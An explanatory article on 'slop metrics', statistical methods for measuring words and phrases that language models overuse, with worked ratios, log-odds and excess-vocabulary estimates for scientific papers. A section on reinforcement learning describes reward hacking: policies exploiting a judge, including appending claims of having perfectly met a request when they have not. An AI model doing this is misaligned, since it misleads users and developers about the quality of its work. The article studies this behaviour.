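# Slop metrics: measuring overused phrasing in language-model prose

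## What a slop metric is and what it is asked to show

A slop metric is an automatic measure of how much a text or set of texts uses wording that large language models overuse. These models are the programs behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude, and they produce text by predicting how it should continue. A reader may find nothing odd in a single answer but will start to recognise repeated names and phrases after reading fifty. In story after story, the heroine is named Elara and speaks in a "voice barely above a whisper". Essays and other functional prose keep using the construction "it's not X, it's Y". *Antislop* (Paech, Roush and colleagues, 2025) opens with these examples and calls such repetitive wording "slop".

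Slop metrics put a number on a reader's impression that a text overuses certain phrases. They usually count n-grams, which are runs of n consecutive words. "A whisper" is a bigram (two words) and "above a whisper" is a trigram (three). To find a pattern like "It's not X, it's Y", a program has to search for the fixed words and allow any words in place of X and Y. A raw count isn't very informative, since "the" is more common than "Elara" in almost any story and readers don't object to it. Readers notice a pattern when it appears more often than they expect from human writing. Metrics therefore compare the model's text with a reference corpus, a body of human writing that provides normal frequencies, or use an existing list of suspect patterns.

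A slop metric's results depend on its reference corpus. If the corpus held only Victorian novels, a story set in the present would seem to overuse the word "phone". Paech and colleagues use general word-frequency data for single words. For longer runs of words, they use stories from Reddit and books from Project Gutenberg, a free online library of mostly older works, which is a sensible match for fiction.

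### Where the word comes from

"Slop" meant soft mud in the 1700s, food waste in the 1800s, and later rubbish in general, according to Merriam-Webster's *2025 Word of the Year* (2025). People seem to have begun applying it to AI around 2022, when image generators reached the public. The Star's *First came 'spam'. Now, with AI, we've got 'slop'* (2024), a New York Times text, traces the word through 4chan, Hacker News and YouTube comments. O'Toole's *Word* (2024), a post to the American Dialect Society's mailing list, gives early uses: "AI-generated slop" appeared in a Rolling Stone article in January 2024, and on 6 May 2024 the online writer deepfates predicted that "slop" would become the term for unwanted AI content, as "spam" had for unwanted email. Two days later the developer Simon Willison took up the comparison in a widely noticed blog post. "Slop" lost Oxford's 2024 contest to "brain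 rot", according to Willison's *2025 Word of the Year* (2025), and Merriam-Webster chose it as its word of the year in 2025.

In this wide sense, slop is low-quality digital content that people produce with AI, usually in bulk, including videos and fake news as well as prose. Willison (2024), in *Slop is the new name for unwanted AI-generated content*, adds the condition that the content must be "mindlessly generated and thrust upon someone who didn't ask for it". Under that definition, the same paragraph can be slop when somebody posts it unread and a useful draft when the person who requested it reads it in private, so counting words cannot distinguish the two cases.

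Even for text alone, the wide sense of "slop" includes much that a phrase counter cannot measure. In *Measuring AI "Slop" in Text*, Shaib, Chakrabarty and colleagues (2025) asked 19 people with backgrounds in fields such as writing, journalism, linguistics and philosophy to define slop, and sorted their answers by theme. Irrelevance came up in nine answers, factual problems and repetition in seven each, and formulaic sentence structure in two. A program can count repeated words and sentence structures fairly easily, but checking whether a sentence is true or answers the question is harder.

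In "slop metric", "slop" has its narrow sense of wording that language models overuse so much that readers notice it. The wide sense is better called "low-quality generated content", so that "slop" can refer only to the wording.

### How a model learns to write for a score

Some developers train new models on text that older chatbots wrote, and the new models pick up the older chatbots' stock phrases. Reinforcement learning is another suspected source of these phrases. In this stage of training, a model produces answers and shifts towards those that score well.

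A simple program can score mathematics and programming by comparing the answer with the correct one or running the code against tests. Fiction has no correct answer to compare against, and *Writing-Zero* (Jia, Yang and colleagues, 2025) cites a Chinese saying that there is no absolute first place in the literary arts. Developers therefore use a second model to score fiction, and this model comes in two main forms.

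A reward model learns from human preferences. People read pairs of texts and pick the better one, and the reward model learns to give each text a single score, such that the gap between two scores predicts the choice. In the standard version, the Bradley-Terry model, the probability that people prefer text A to text B is

P(A over B) = 1 / (1 + e^−(score of A − score of B)).

If A and B have equal scores, each should win half the time. If A scores one point higher, it should win about 73% of the time, and if it scores two points higher, about 88%.

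A judge is a language model prompted to score or compare texts, often with a rubric, a written list of criteria. It needs no preference training of its own, although some developers add it. For example, Jia and colleagues train a judge to write a critique of two responses before scoring them.

The model in training is the policy. With either scorer, a common form of training goes like this:

1. The policy receives a prompt, say a request for a short story about a lighthouse keeper.
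2. It writes several different stories in answer. Each of them is a rollout.
3. The reward model or judge gives every rollout a score.
4. The training program subtracts the group's average score from each rollout's own score. The result is the rollout's advantage.
5. The program updates the policy, making rollouts with a positive advantage more likely in future and those with a negative advantage less likely.

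Suppose four stories score 7, 5, 4 and 4. The average is 5, so the advantages are +2, 0, −1 and −1, and the update pushes the policy towards the first story and away from the last two. The process then repeats with new prompts. *Mitigating Reward Hacking in Preference Reward Models with Evolving Penalties* (Baldo, Farinhas and colleagues, 2026) used 32 prompts per step and 16 rollouts per prompt for 200 steps, or about 100,000 scored texts in one training run.

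The update works only from the scores. It contains no separate information about whether the first story was better, or why it scored well, and this is where the trouble can start. Wang, Hao and colleagues (2026), in *Reproducing, Analyzing, and Detecting Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, write a judge's score as a sum:

score = true quality + bias + noise.

Bias covers every feature that moves the score without making the text better. Earlier research has found that language-model judges tend to favour answers that are long, flattering, or vouch for their own correctness. Noise is random error that roughly cancels out over thousands of rollouts, whereas bias pushes scores in the same direction each time. If two stories are equally good but one earns an extra half point for a closing paragraph that praises the story, the update makes such paragraphs more likely. The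 policy can also add such a paragraph to any story, which is easier than inventing a better plot.

Wang and colleagues say that reward hacking is under way when the average bias in the policy's output rises while average true quality stays flat or falls. In writing, reward hacking takes the form of judge exploitation, in which the score from a judge or reward model goes up but the writing does not improve. Jia and colleagues describe a case from creative writing in which models append long explanations of how perfectly they have met the user's request, even when they have not met it. Selection by score is enough to produce this behavior, and the policy does not need to be aware that it is misleading anyone.

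A developer cannot tell exploitation from progress by looking at the training curve alone, because the reward-model score rises in both cases and nobody can observe true quality directly. Baldo and colleagues treat a falling score on an outside benchmark, alongside a rising reward-model score, as the sign of reward hacking. This check is reasonable, but a language model also grades the counselling benchmark they use, and it may have its own biases. Human readers would be better but far more expensive. A slop metric is attractive here because it is cheap, gives the same result every time, and, in its simplest forms, involves no judge.

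### Three claims that can come apart

People may also cite a high count on a slop metric as evidence that a machine wrote the text, that the text is bad, or that training exploited a judge, but each of these claims needs its own evidence.

A slop metric can mislead about who wrote a text. "Delve" has a reputation as a chatbot word because it spread through scientific papers after chatbots did. If a biologist had used "delve" in her abstracts since the 1990s, a metric that counts the word would rate her papers as machine-typical. That would be accurate about her wording, even though a machine didn't write them. Readers can also suspect human prose. Shaib and colleagues print part of a news article that a person wrote, with indicators of slop marked in it. Their material also includes news articles by models that were prompted to avoid the obvious signs of machine writing, and a low count on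 such an article would not mean that a person wrote it.

Quality is a separate question from authorship. Suppose a novelist has a model draft the same story ten times and publishes the tenth version with a few changes. Readers enjoy it, although the heroine is still called Elara, a name that models overuse. A slop metric might correctly identify the story as machine-written, but that would not make the story worse. Scientific American's *The Slop Cycle* argues that much AI output is rubbish but that many works made under human guidance are original and affecting. Plenty of bad writing, such as a dull committee report from 1985, contains no chatbot phrases and would easily pass a slop metric.

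A policy can exploit a judge without using unusual words. Baldo and colleagues trained a policy to write short stories for a reward model, while another language model looked through samples of the rollouts for bad habits that the reward model seemed to encourage. One habit it reported was continuing a story for several paragraphs after the plot had resolved, restating the themes and closing on a poetic line. A policy might learn to write such endings if length and sentiment raise the score, but a list of stock phrases would miss them because every word can be ordinary. Stock phrases also don't prove that a model exploited a judge. A model may write "voice barely above a whisper" because the phrase was common in the text it learned from.

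### One text, one model, a whole corpus

What a count can support also depends on how much text goes into it, and whose.

At the smallest scale, a slop metric covers a single text. *LLM cliché highlighter* (Willison, 2026) marks ten common patterns in an article the user pastes in, including chains of the form "no X, no Y". It shows an editor exactly which sentences to look at, but a single text provides little data for measurement. A short story may contain one stock phrase or none, and the difference could easily be chance.

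A researcher can collect thousands of texts from one model, which gives more evidence than a single text and reveals habits that show only across many texts. Baldo and colleagues give the example of a reply that starts with "Okay", which is harmless once but a problem when most replies do it. Gwern similarly writes in *mode collapse*, an essay on how models lose variety, that the loss shows across many outputs but hardly at all in casual use. The overused item can be unexpected. Ace Linguist (2026), quoting Wired, notes that the 2026 instructions for Codex CLI, a coding tool, told the model never to talk about goblins, gremlins, raccoons or pigeons unless they were relevant to the request. Presumably the model had been bringing them up often.

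Overused phrasing can be a fault in a model's output as a whole even when it does no harm in any single text. The reader of one story loses nothing when its heroine is named Elara, but a magazine editor who receives fifty submissions about Elara has reason to complain, even if each story is good. The complaint is about the model's range, so rating the stories one by one would miss the problem. Judge exploitation also has to be studied across many outputs, because it is a claim about what training did to a particular policy. To test it, a researcher needs many outputs from before and after training, or from several points along the way, and independent evidence of their quality.

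A corpus such as a year of scientific abstracts mixes the work of many authors, and usually nobody knows which of them used a chatbot. A researcher can still check whether a word's frequency rises faster than its earlier history would predict. The result may suggest how common machine assistance has become, but it cannot identify the papers concerned, because some people used the word all along and others may have picked it up from what they read. In *Content for Content's Sake*, the software developer Ronacher (2026) reports noticing certain words more often than before. He suspected language models and examined 90 days of his own coding sessions, but he says he does not know whether the models caused the change.

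## Comparing word and phrase frequencies with human text

The most direct way to find a model's overused phrases is to have it write many texts, count the words and phrases in them, and divide each frequency by the frequency in human writing. Paech and colleagues, whose *Antislop* paper appeared at the machine-learning conference ICLR in 2026, profiled dozens of models in this way. For a pattern p, which can be a word, a bigram or a trigram, the frequency ratio is

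ratio(p) = frequency of p in model text / frequency of p in human text.

The ratio is a pattern's frequency in the model's text divided by its frequency in human text. Each frequency is measured relative to the size of its corpus, so the two corpora can differ in size. A ratio of 1 means the model and people use the pattern equally often, and a ratio of 50 means the model uses it fifty times as often.

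### From 2,000 stories to a list of ratios

The calculation has four steps:

1. The model writes 2,000 stories in answer to creative-writing prompts from Reddit. The settings for Gemma-3-12b, a small Google model, ask for 1,000 words per story, so the sample comes to two million words at most.
2. A program counts the single words in the stories. It then removes stopwords, which are very common words such as "the", "her" and "against", and counts the bigrams and trigrams in what remains.
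3. The program looks up how often people use each pattern. For single words it consults wordfreq, a free database of word frequencies, and for bigrams and trigrams the Reddit and Project Gutenberg texts.
4. It divides the first frequency by the second and sorts the patterns by the result.

Removing stopwords turns "heart hammered against her ribs" into "heart hammered ribs", so versions with "his ribs" or "my ribs" count as the same phrase. It also produces some odd entries. One common trigram is "could shake feeling", which presumably comes from "couldn't shake the feeling" and has lost its negation. Another is "something else something", which probably spans two sentences.

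Some researchers advise against removing stopwords at all. Monroe, Colaresi and Quinn (2008), in *Fightin’ Words*, looked for the words that distinguish Democrats from Republicans in US Senate speeches, which is statistically the same problem as distinguishing models from people. They point out that a stopword list would delete "her" from a debate about abortion, where the word plainly matters. In a slop metric, the list would also delete stock phrases made up entirely of common words, such as "it is what it is", before they could be counted.

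Paech and colleagues report that "elara" occurs 85,513 times as often in Gemma-3-12b's output as in human text. The ratio is 3,833 for "unsettlingly", 2,882 for "shimmered" and 2,043 for "stammered". Among trigrams, "heart hammered ribs" has the highest ratio at 1,192, followed by "voice trembling slightly" at 731.

The larger English word list in Speer's *wordfreq* includes words that occur as rarely as about once per 100 million words. If "elara" is right at that limit, its ratio of 85,513 means the name makes up about 855 of every million words in Gemma's stories, or one word in 1,170 on average. If people use the name more often than that, Gemma's rate must be higher too. The mentions presumably cluster in stories with a character named Elara.

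The ratio for "elara" compares Gemma with general English, but the ratio for "heart hammered ribs" compares it with fiction, so the seventyfold difference between the ratios does not mean that Gemma overuses "elara" seventy times as badly.

### Slop fingerprints

A slop fingerprint is the list of patterns that one model overuses most. Paech and colleagues take the 120 words, 40 bigrams and 40 trigrams with the highest ratios. A pattern qualifies only if it occurs in answers to at least three prompts. Without this rule, a character's name like "Brannigan" could get on the list by occurring thirty times in one story and almost never in human text.

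They compared the fingerprints of 67 models and found a good deal of overlap. The table shows some of the patterns that occur on the most lists.

| Word | Share of the 67 lists | Trigram | Share of the 67 lists |
|---|---|---|---|
| flickered | 98.5% | voice barely whisper | 68.7% |
| flicker | 94.0% | said voice low | 61.2% |
| flickering | 92.5% | air thick scent | 49.3% |
| leaned | 82.1% | took deep breath | 44.8% |
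| muttered | 82.1% | smile playing lips | 43.3% |

"Flickered" is on every list but one, and "voice barely whisper" is on 46 of the 67. These shares show how many models overuse a pattern, and raw counts help show how heavily each model does so. One version of Mistral Small produced "eyes never leaving" 102 times and "voice barely whisper" 62 times over 96 prompts, often enough for anyone reading the stories in sequence to notice.

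The program treats each form of a word as a separate pattern, so forms of "flicker" can take up three of the 120 places. The prompts also affect the lists. "Containment" is on 77.6% of them and "addendum" on 74.6%, although neither is an obvious word for stories to overuse, possibly because several prompts asked for mock reports about captured monsters, a popular kind of online fiction. The three-prompt rule would not remove such words, because it only guards against a single unusual prompt.

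Fingerprints can also show which models resemble each other. Paech and colleagues compare two models' lists by rank. If "flickered" is third on one list and tenth on the other, its ranks differ by seven, and the average of these differences is the distance between the models. A clustering program then builds a tree by joining the closest models first. Models from the same family tend to sit on neighbouring branches, so a list made for one family will miss some patterns in another, even though nearly all models share some.

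Paech's *Slop Forensics Toolkit* describes another way to build the tree, using software that biologists use for DNA. The method represents each model as a string of ones and zeros that record which patterns are on its list, and the software looks for the tree that needs the fewest changes from branch to branch. The resulting tree is weak evidence of the models' ancestry. A species normally inherits its genes from its ancestors, but a developer can train a model on text from several unrelated chatbots. Two models may also share a phrase because both learned from the same novels.

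### How a handful of occurrences can produce a huge ratio

The ratio depends heavily on the human count, which may be tiny for a rare phrase. Suppose a phrase occurs 40 times in 2 million words of model text and once in 50 million words of human text. Its rate is 20 per million words in the model text and 0.02 per million in the human text, so the ratio is 1,000. With two more occurrences in the human text, the ratio would be 333. With none, it would be infinite.

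Chance alone could easily produce differences of this size. Suppose that people use the phrase twice per 50 million words, which makes the true ratio 500. If the occurrences are independent, about 14% of samples of that size would contain no occurrence, 27% one, 27% two and 18% three. The same model could therefore get a ratio of 1,000 or 333 for the same phrase, depending on which books went into the corpus.

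Ranking patterns by ratio makes the problem worse. Among many thousands of patterns, the largest ratios will often belong to those whose human count was low by chance. The sample output of skills.sh's *Slop Score Analysis*, a small tool for checking files, includes the bigram "heavier like" with a ratio of 7,364 and a count of five.

The Senate speeches show the same effect in human language. Monroe and colleagues compared what the parties said about abortion in 1999 and 2000. The odds that a Republican would use "baby" or a related form were 5.4 times those for a Democrat. The ratio for "April" was higher, at 7.4, although "baby" is a far better guide to how the two sides argued.

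The usual remedy is to set a minimum count, but Monroe and colleagues argue that this mostly shifts the problem to words just above the minimum. They cite a list in the book *Freakonomics* of the baby names that best indicate educated parents, such as Lucienne and Dov. The list considered only names with at least ten bearers, and Monroe and colleagues suspect that most of the names on it had barely that many. Requiring a phrase to appear in responses to at least three prompts has the same limitation. It removes a name that belongs to a single story, but a phrase from four stories still passes, and its ratio may depend on a single human occurrence.

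Even so, Gemma clearly overuses "elara", since a name that accounts for one word in 1,170 must occur well over a thousand times in the sample. The figure of 85,513 is less secure because its denominator, the human frequency, is very small. Paech and colleagues give the ratio for "heart hammered ribs" without the underlying counts, so readers cannot calculate a margin of error.

### Smoothing and log-odds

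The simplest fix is additive smoothing, which adds a small number, commonly 0.5, to every count before dividing. The invented phrase's counts become 40.5 in the model text and 1.5 in the human text, and its ratio falls from 1,000 to 675. If the phrase occurred three times in the human text, the smoothed ratio would be 289. Smoothing also gives a phrase that never occurs in the human text a large but finite ratio.

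The result depends on the number added. Adding 1 instead of 0.5 lowers the ratio from 675 to about 513. Smoothing also does not stop rare items from dominating a ranking. When Monroe and colleagues added 0.5 to the Senate counts, the words ranked most partisan on abortion still included "Chinese" and "bankruptcy".

They therefore calculate how uncertain each comparison is. Let m be the number of times a pattern occurs in M words of model text, and h the number of times it occurs in H words of human text. The researcher adds a extra occurrences of the pattern to each side, and A is the total of these additions over all patterns. The log-odds ratio is

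d = ln[(m + a) / (M + A − m − a)] − ln[(h + a) / (H + A − h − a)].

Each fraction gives the odds of the pattern against everything else in the text. For rare patterns, d is almost exactly the natural logarithm of the smoothed ratio. The logarithm makes the scale symmetrical, so a pattern ten times as common in model text as in human text scores about +2.3, and one that is one-tenth as common scores about −2.3.

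The variance of d, which measures its uncertainty, is approximately

variance = 1/(m + a) + 1/(h + a).

Dividing d by the square root of the variance gives a z-score, the number of standard errors between the result and "no difference". For the invented phrase with a = 0.5, d is ln 675, or about 6.5. The variance is 1/40.5 + 1/1.5, or about 0.69, and nearly all of it comes from the human text. Its square root is 0.83, so the z-score is 7.8. The usual 95% range for the ratio is about 130 to 3,400.

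The table applies the same calculation to four invented patterns, ignoring A for simplicity.

| Occurrences in 2 million model words | Occurrences in 50 million human words | Plain ratio | Ratio after adding 0.5 | 95% range | z-score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 40 | 1 | 1,000 | 675 | 130 to 3,400 | 7.8 |
| 40 | 3 | 333 | 289 | 97 to 860 | 10.2 |
| 3 | 0 | infinite | 175 | 9 to 3,400 | 3.4 |
| 4,000 | 5,000 | 20 | 20 | 19 to 21 | 141 |

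The plain ratio ranks the pattern with three occurrences first and the one with 4,000 last, while the z-score reverses their positions. Readers would probably prefer the z-score's ranking, because in 1,000-word stories the pattern with 4,000 occurrences appears twice per story, while the phrase with a ratio of 1,000 appears once in fifty stories.

The z-score's variance formula is an approximation that works poorly when a count is close to zero. The score rises from 7.8 to 10.2 when the human count goes from one to three, although two more human uses should not strengthen the case that the model overuses the phrase. The score also increases with the number of occurrences, so a very common word can score high on a small difference. If "the" made up 5.1% of the model's words and 5.0% of the human ones, its z-score would be about 6, not far below that of the invented phrase, but readers would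 not notice the difference. A cautious ranking could instead use the lower end of the 95% range, which gives 130, 97, 9 and 19 for the four patterns.

Monroe and colleagues also met the problem with common words, and they reduced it by adding occurrences in proportion to how common each word is in Senate speech generally, instead of adding the same number for every word. "The" therefore receives many extra occurrences and a rare word very few. This is an informative prior, a starting assumption that both sides talk like the average senator until the data show otherwise. After the change, "the", "of", "you", "not" and "be" dropped out of the top twenty Republican words on abortion, and words such as "infant", "alive" and "brutal" took their place.

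Pooling the two corpora gives 41 occurrences of the invented phrase in 52 million words. A prior worth 2 million words then adds about 1.6 occurrences and 2 million words to each side. This lowers the ratio from 1,000 to about 210, or from 333 to about 116 if the phrase occurs three times in the human corpus. A prior worth 20 million words would lower the ratio of 1,000 to about 11. A ratio calculated with a prior is therefore hard to interpret unless the researcher also states how strong the prior was.

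Even with a well-chosen prior, the formulas introduce error by treating every word as an independent draw. Words in stories cluster, because a writer who names a character once is likely to do so again soon. Eighty mentions of Elara may come from four stories, which is much weaker evidence that a model overuses the name than eighty stories with one mention each. Counting the stories that contain a pattern, instead of its occurrences, avoids most of this error.

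### Choosing the human text

A statistical correction can account for chance, but not for a reference corpus that is the wrong kind of text, such as the wrong genre. Speer's wordfreq combines seven kinds of source for English: Wikipedia, film and television subtitles, news, books, web pages, Twitter and Reddit. For each word, it discards the highest and lowest source frequencies and averages the rest, which stops one unusual source from distorting the result. But if a word is common in books and rare everywhere else, wordfreq may discard its frequency in books.

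This matters for a fingerprint made from stories. "Muttered", "nodded", "grinned" and "murmured" are each on more than 70% of the 67 lists, and all of them are ordinary words in novels and unusual ones in news reports or tweets. The ratio for such a word is really a product of two ratios:

model stories / general text = (model stories / human stories) × (human stories / general text).

Only the first factor on the right concerns the model. Gemma's ratio for "stammered" is 2,043. If human storytellers used the word fifty times as often as people do in general, Gemma would use it about 41 times as often as human storytellers, which would still be heavy overuse but far less than the ratio of 2,043 suggests.

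But genre does not fully explain the fingerprints. Paech and colleagues also made lists for some human authors and placed them on the same tree as the models. The closest model to these authors was a version of Gemma that the researchers had trained to avoid its overused patterns. If the lists reflected only the difference between fiction and general English, this training should not have moved Gemma towards the human authors.

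The reference corpus for bigrams and trigrams is fiction, and the main difficulty is its age. Project Gutenberg's older books use dated phrases in dialogue and in descriptions of movement, while the Reddit stories are modern. The ratio of a phrase's frequency in model text to its frequency in the corpus therefore depends on how much of each the corpus contains. Suppose that a modern phrase occurs once per million words on Reddit and once per 100 million in old books, and that a model uses it 20 times per million. For the same model text, the ratio is 20 against Reddit alone, about 40 against an equal mixture, and over 180 against a corpus that is nine-tenths old books.

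Both sources also leave out most recent published novels. A phrase that is common in contemporary thrillers could therefore look typical of language models only because amateur writers on Reddit and Victorian novelists rarely used it.

The plain ratio is undefined for patterns that do not occur in the human text. By default, wordfreq returns zero for a word outside its list. Speer suggests that users may prefer to substitute the lowest frequency on the list, which is a crude form of smoothing. Paech and colleagues keep absent patterns on separate lists, which supplied 480 of the 2,000 patterns they chose for Gemma to avoid. Absence is weaker evidence for a trigram than for a word, because there are so many possible trigrams that any corpus will lack many natural ones.

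A newer corpus would solve the problem of age but might contain text that models wrote. Suppose that a share c of the reference corpus is machine-written and uses a pattern as often as the model under study does. If the true ratio is r, the measured ratio becomes

r / (1 − c + c × r).

If 1% of the human reference corpus is machine text, a true ratio of 1,000 shrinks to 91, and at 10% it shrinks to about 10. The measured ratio can never exceed 1/c, where c is the share of machine text in the corpus. A true ratio of 3 hardly changes at 1%, so contamination most reduces the ratios that are the strongest signs of overuse.

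Wordfreq stops at about 2021, partly because machine-written text filled the open web, one of the database's sources, and skewed the frequencies. Speer had announced by September 2024 that the data would not be updated again, and jmason.ie (2024) published an excerpt from the notice that month. *Why wordfreq will not be updated*, which Tesio posted to a mailing list, contains a longer excerpt. In it, Speer wrote, "I don't think anyone has reliable information about post-2021 language usage by humans." Speer's other reasons were that Twitter had closed its data feed, Reddit had begun to sell archives that it used to give away, and Speer no longer wanted to do work that could benefit generative AI.

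Ending the reference data in 2021 keeps nearly all chatbot prose out of the word frequencies, but it also leaves out later changes in the language. "ChatGPT" was not a word before 2022, so an essay about chatbots would appear to greatly overuse it, whether a person or a model wrote the essay.

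## Counting “delve”: excess words in scientific papers

Journals published millions of scientific papers before chatbots existed, and these provide a reference corpus in the same genre. Researchers can use it to estimate how often a word would have appeared in 2024 if its earlier trend had continued, without needing any model output. Kobak, González-Márquez and colleagues (2025) did this in *Delving into LLM-assisted writing in biomedical publications through excess vocabulary*, using 15.1 million English-language abstracts from 2010 to 2024 in PubMed, an index of biomedical research.

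The method comes from studies of excess deaths, in which statisticians compare the deaths during a pandemic with the number they would have expected from earlier years. Kobak and colleagues did the same with words. For each word and year, they calculated the share of abstracts that contained the word at least once. An abstract that repeats "delves" five times therefore counts once. They then projected the share for 2024 from the two years before chatbots spread:

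expected share in 2024 = share in 2022 + 2 × (share in 2022 − share in 2021).

They left out 2023 because chatbots could already have affected it. If a word became rarer between 2021 and 2022, they used its 2022 share as the expected share. This is cautious because a higher expected share makes the measured excess smaller.

Suppose a word appeared in 1.0% of abstracts in 2021 and 1.2% in 2022. Its expected share in 2024 is 1.6%. If it actually appeared in 4.0%, its excess frequency (observed share minus expected share) is 2.4 percentage points, and its excess ratio (observed share divided by expected share) is 2.5.

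The ratio highlights rare words. "Delves" appeared in 28 times as many abstracts in 2024 as its trend predicted, "underscores" in 13.8 times as many and "showcasing" in 10.7 times as many. The excess frequency highlights common words, such as "potential" (5.2 percentage points), "findings" (4.1) and "crucial" (3.7). Words whose use rose sharply after chatbots spread are called marker words, because researchers take them as a sign of model-assisted writing.

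### Excess words before chatbots

Medical vocabulary changes every year even without chatbots, so Kobak and colleagues repeated the analysis for each year from 2013. "Ebola" had a ratio of 9.9 in 2015, and "zika" had a ratio of 40.4 in 2017, higher than that of "delves". A high ratio therefore doesn't prove that chatbots were involved. But both diseases remained minor topics in medicine as a whole, and no word had an excess frequency above one percentage point in any year from 2013 to 2019.

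The pandemic then pushed some words to ratios above 1,000 and excess frequencies of up to six percentage points. Kobak and colleagues counted the words that passed a fixed threshold on either measure each year. They found 190 in 2021, the most of any pandemic year, and 454 in 2024. These totals count "delve" and "delves" as separate words, but merging such forms still gives 180 for 2021 and 343 for 2024.

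The two years also differ in the kind of word that rose. Kobak and colleagues sorted all 900 excess words from 2013 to 2024 into content words and style words, without seeing which year each came from. The pandemic words were almost all content words, such as "respiratory" and the drug name "remdesivir". The 2024 words were almost all style words, such as "intricate" and "notably". A new disease can explain a rise in "remdesivir", but it is hard to think of a medical discovery that would explain a rise in "notably". Together with the timing, this makes chatbots by far the most likely cause.

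### At least 13.5% of abstracts

A word's excess frequency also gives a minimum for the share of abstracts that had help from a model. The share of abstracts containing "potential" was 5.2 percentage points higher than expected. If authors who worked without a model kept to the earlier trend, the additional abstracts came from authors who used one, so at least 5.2% of abstracts had such help. The true figure is probably higher, because many assisted abstracts do not contain "potential" and others would have contained it anyway.

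Kobak and colleagues raised this minimum by counting abstracts that contain at least one word from a set. The excess frequency was 13.6 percentage points for a set of 291 rarer style words and 13.4 for a separate set of ten common words, including "across", "crucial" and "insights". The average, 13.5%, is their lower bound for 2024 and corresponds to at least 200,000 papers a year. A set of four pandemic words ("covid", "pandemic", "coronavirus" and "sars") had an excess frequency of 6.9 percentage points in 2021, so models affected at least about twice as large a share of abstracts in 2024 as the pandemic did at its peak.

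The lower bound has risen as data came in. A preprint of the same work by Kobak and colleagues, *Delving into ChatGPT usage in academic writing through excess vocabulary* (2025), covered abstracts only up to June 2024 and gave a bound of 11%. The Scimex news release *AI Chatbots might be helping to write more than 1 in 10* mistakes the bound for a maximum, reporting that "as much as 13.5%" of abstracts included excess words. It also confuses the excess with the share of abstracts that contain the words, which is much larger.

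The lower bound varied widely between groups of papers, from about 5% for the United Kingdom to 41% for computational papers from China. Kobak and colleagues suspected that the true rate everywhere was closer to the highest bounds, because these may come from authors who leave a chatbot's wording unchanged, but lower bounds alone cannot show whether they were right.

### From a lower bound to an estimate

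Holzwarth, González-Márquez and Kobak (2026), in *Most Biomedical Publications Show Signs of LLM-Assisted Writing*, tried to estimate the actual share of papers written with LLM assistance. They used the full texts of 1,194,287 English-language papers from 2017 to 2025 in PubMed Central (PMC), an open-access archive. Every paper had an Introduction, Methods, Results and Discussion, so the sample leaves out most reviews and opinion pieces. The marker words were the 379 style words from the 2024 PubMed abstracts.

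Let q be the observed share of papers that contain a marker word, and β the share of papers written with some help from a model. If p_human is the share of unassisted papers that contain the word, and p_LLM the share of assisted ones, then

q = (1 − β) × p_human + β × p_LLM.

Solving for β gives

β = (q − p_human) / (p_LLM − p_human).

Holzwarth and colleagues estimate p_human by fitting a straight line to the word's share from 2018 to 2022 and extending it. They have no such way to find p_LLM, because nobody knows which papers had help. But p_LLM is a share, so it cannot exceed 1, and replacing it with 1 makes the denominator as large as it can be. The result is a lower bound:

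β ≥ (q − p_human) / (1 − p_human).

In December 2025, 50% of abstracts contained "these", whereas the earlier trend predicted 33%. The excess frequency is 0.50 − 0.33 = 0.17, so the older method gives a lower bound of 17% on the share of abstracts that had help from a language model. The new bound is 0.17 / (1 − 0.33), or about 25%.

The improvement is easier to see from the abstracts without the word "these". If unassisted authors kept to their trend, 67% of their abstracts lacked it, but only 50% of all abstracts did. Unassisted abstracts can therefore make up at most 50/67, or about 75%, of the total, because a larger share would put the overall figure above 50%. That means at least 25% of abstracts must have had help.

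As before, pooling marker words can raise the bound, but the choice of words matters. Holzwarth and colleagues sort the words by how common they are and take all those below a threshold. The 200 rarest words together give a bound of only 11% for December 2025, less than "these" gives alone, because many assisted abstracts contain none of them. A very large set makes the bound sensitive to small errors in the trend, because almost every human paper contains at least one of its words. With an observed share of 99.5%, raising the expected share from 99% to 99.2% lowers the bound from 50% to 37.5%.

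Holzwarth and colleagues therefore try 19 thresholds, discard those with a standard error above 2.5 percentage points, and take the highest bound that remains. At that threshold nearly every paper contains a marker word, so p_LLM must be close to 1. They conclude that the bound is close enough to the true share to serve as an estimate.

That step needs a little more than a high p_LLM. Dividing the bound by the true β gives

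(p_LLM − p_human) / (1 − p_human).

If 84% of unassisted papers and 98% of assisted ones contain a marker word, the bound captures about 88% of the true share. If the figure for unassisted papers is 95%, it captures only 60%, although p_LLM is the same. The method substantially underestimates the use of models unless papers without any marker word are much rarer among assisted papers than among unassisted ones.

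Holzwarth and colleagues tested the procedure on simulated data. They generated 100,000 texts a year and varied the assisted share from 0% to 100%. They used 500 invented marker words, each 1.5 to 6 times as common in assisted texts as in unassisted ones. The estimate was always within two percentage points of the true share, while the largest excess frequency was far below it.

However, the simulation draws each word independently, so assisted texts without any marker become very rare once the program pools many words. In real papers, marker words may cluster. Kousha and Thelwall (2025), in *How much are LLMs changing the language of academic papers after ChatGPT?*, found that 59.3% of the 2024 PMC papers with "delve" also contained "underscore". Some of this overlap would arise even if the words were drawn independently, because papers with "delve" are mostly assisted. But if some authors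 keep all the marker words a chatbot produces and others remove them, more assisted papers will lack every marker than in the simulation. The simulation also treats the human frequencies as known, so it tests the arithmetic and not the trend line.

### Nine papers in ten

Holzwarth and colleagues estimate that 89% of full papers and 68% of abstracts from December 2025 were written with help from a model. In a longer text, an author has more chances to use a model, and the model's marker words have more chances to appear, so the researchers also ran the analysis on random 255-word passages, about the length of an abstract.

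| Part of the paper | Whole part, 2024 | Whole part, December 2025 | 255-word passage, December 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Abstract | 31% | 68% | 67% |
| Introduction | 34% | 63% | 59% |
| Methods | 29% | 54% | 32% |
| Results | 30% | 58% | 46% |
| Discussion | 43% | 78% | 68% |
| Full paper | 52% | 89% | 40% |

The 89% is the share of papers in which a model helped with any part. Among random passages from the full papers, only 40% had help. Passages from the Discussion, where authors interpret their results, were about twice as likely to show help as passages from the Methods. Whole Methods sections showed help much more often than short passages from them, which suggests that authors used models for only some paragraphs.

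For full papers in 2025, the country estimates range from 85% in South Korea to 28% in the United Kingdom, with China at 82%, Taiwan at 80% and the United States at 39%. The combined estimate is 37% for countries where most people are native English speakers and 72% for the rest. A difference in this direction is plausible, since scientists who write in a second language have an obvious use for a chatbot.

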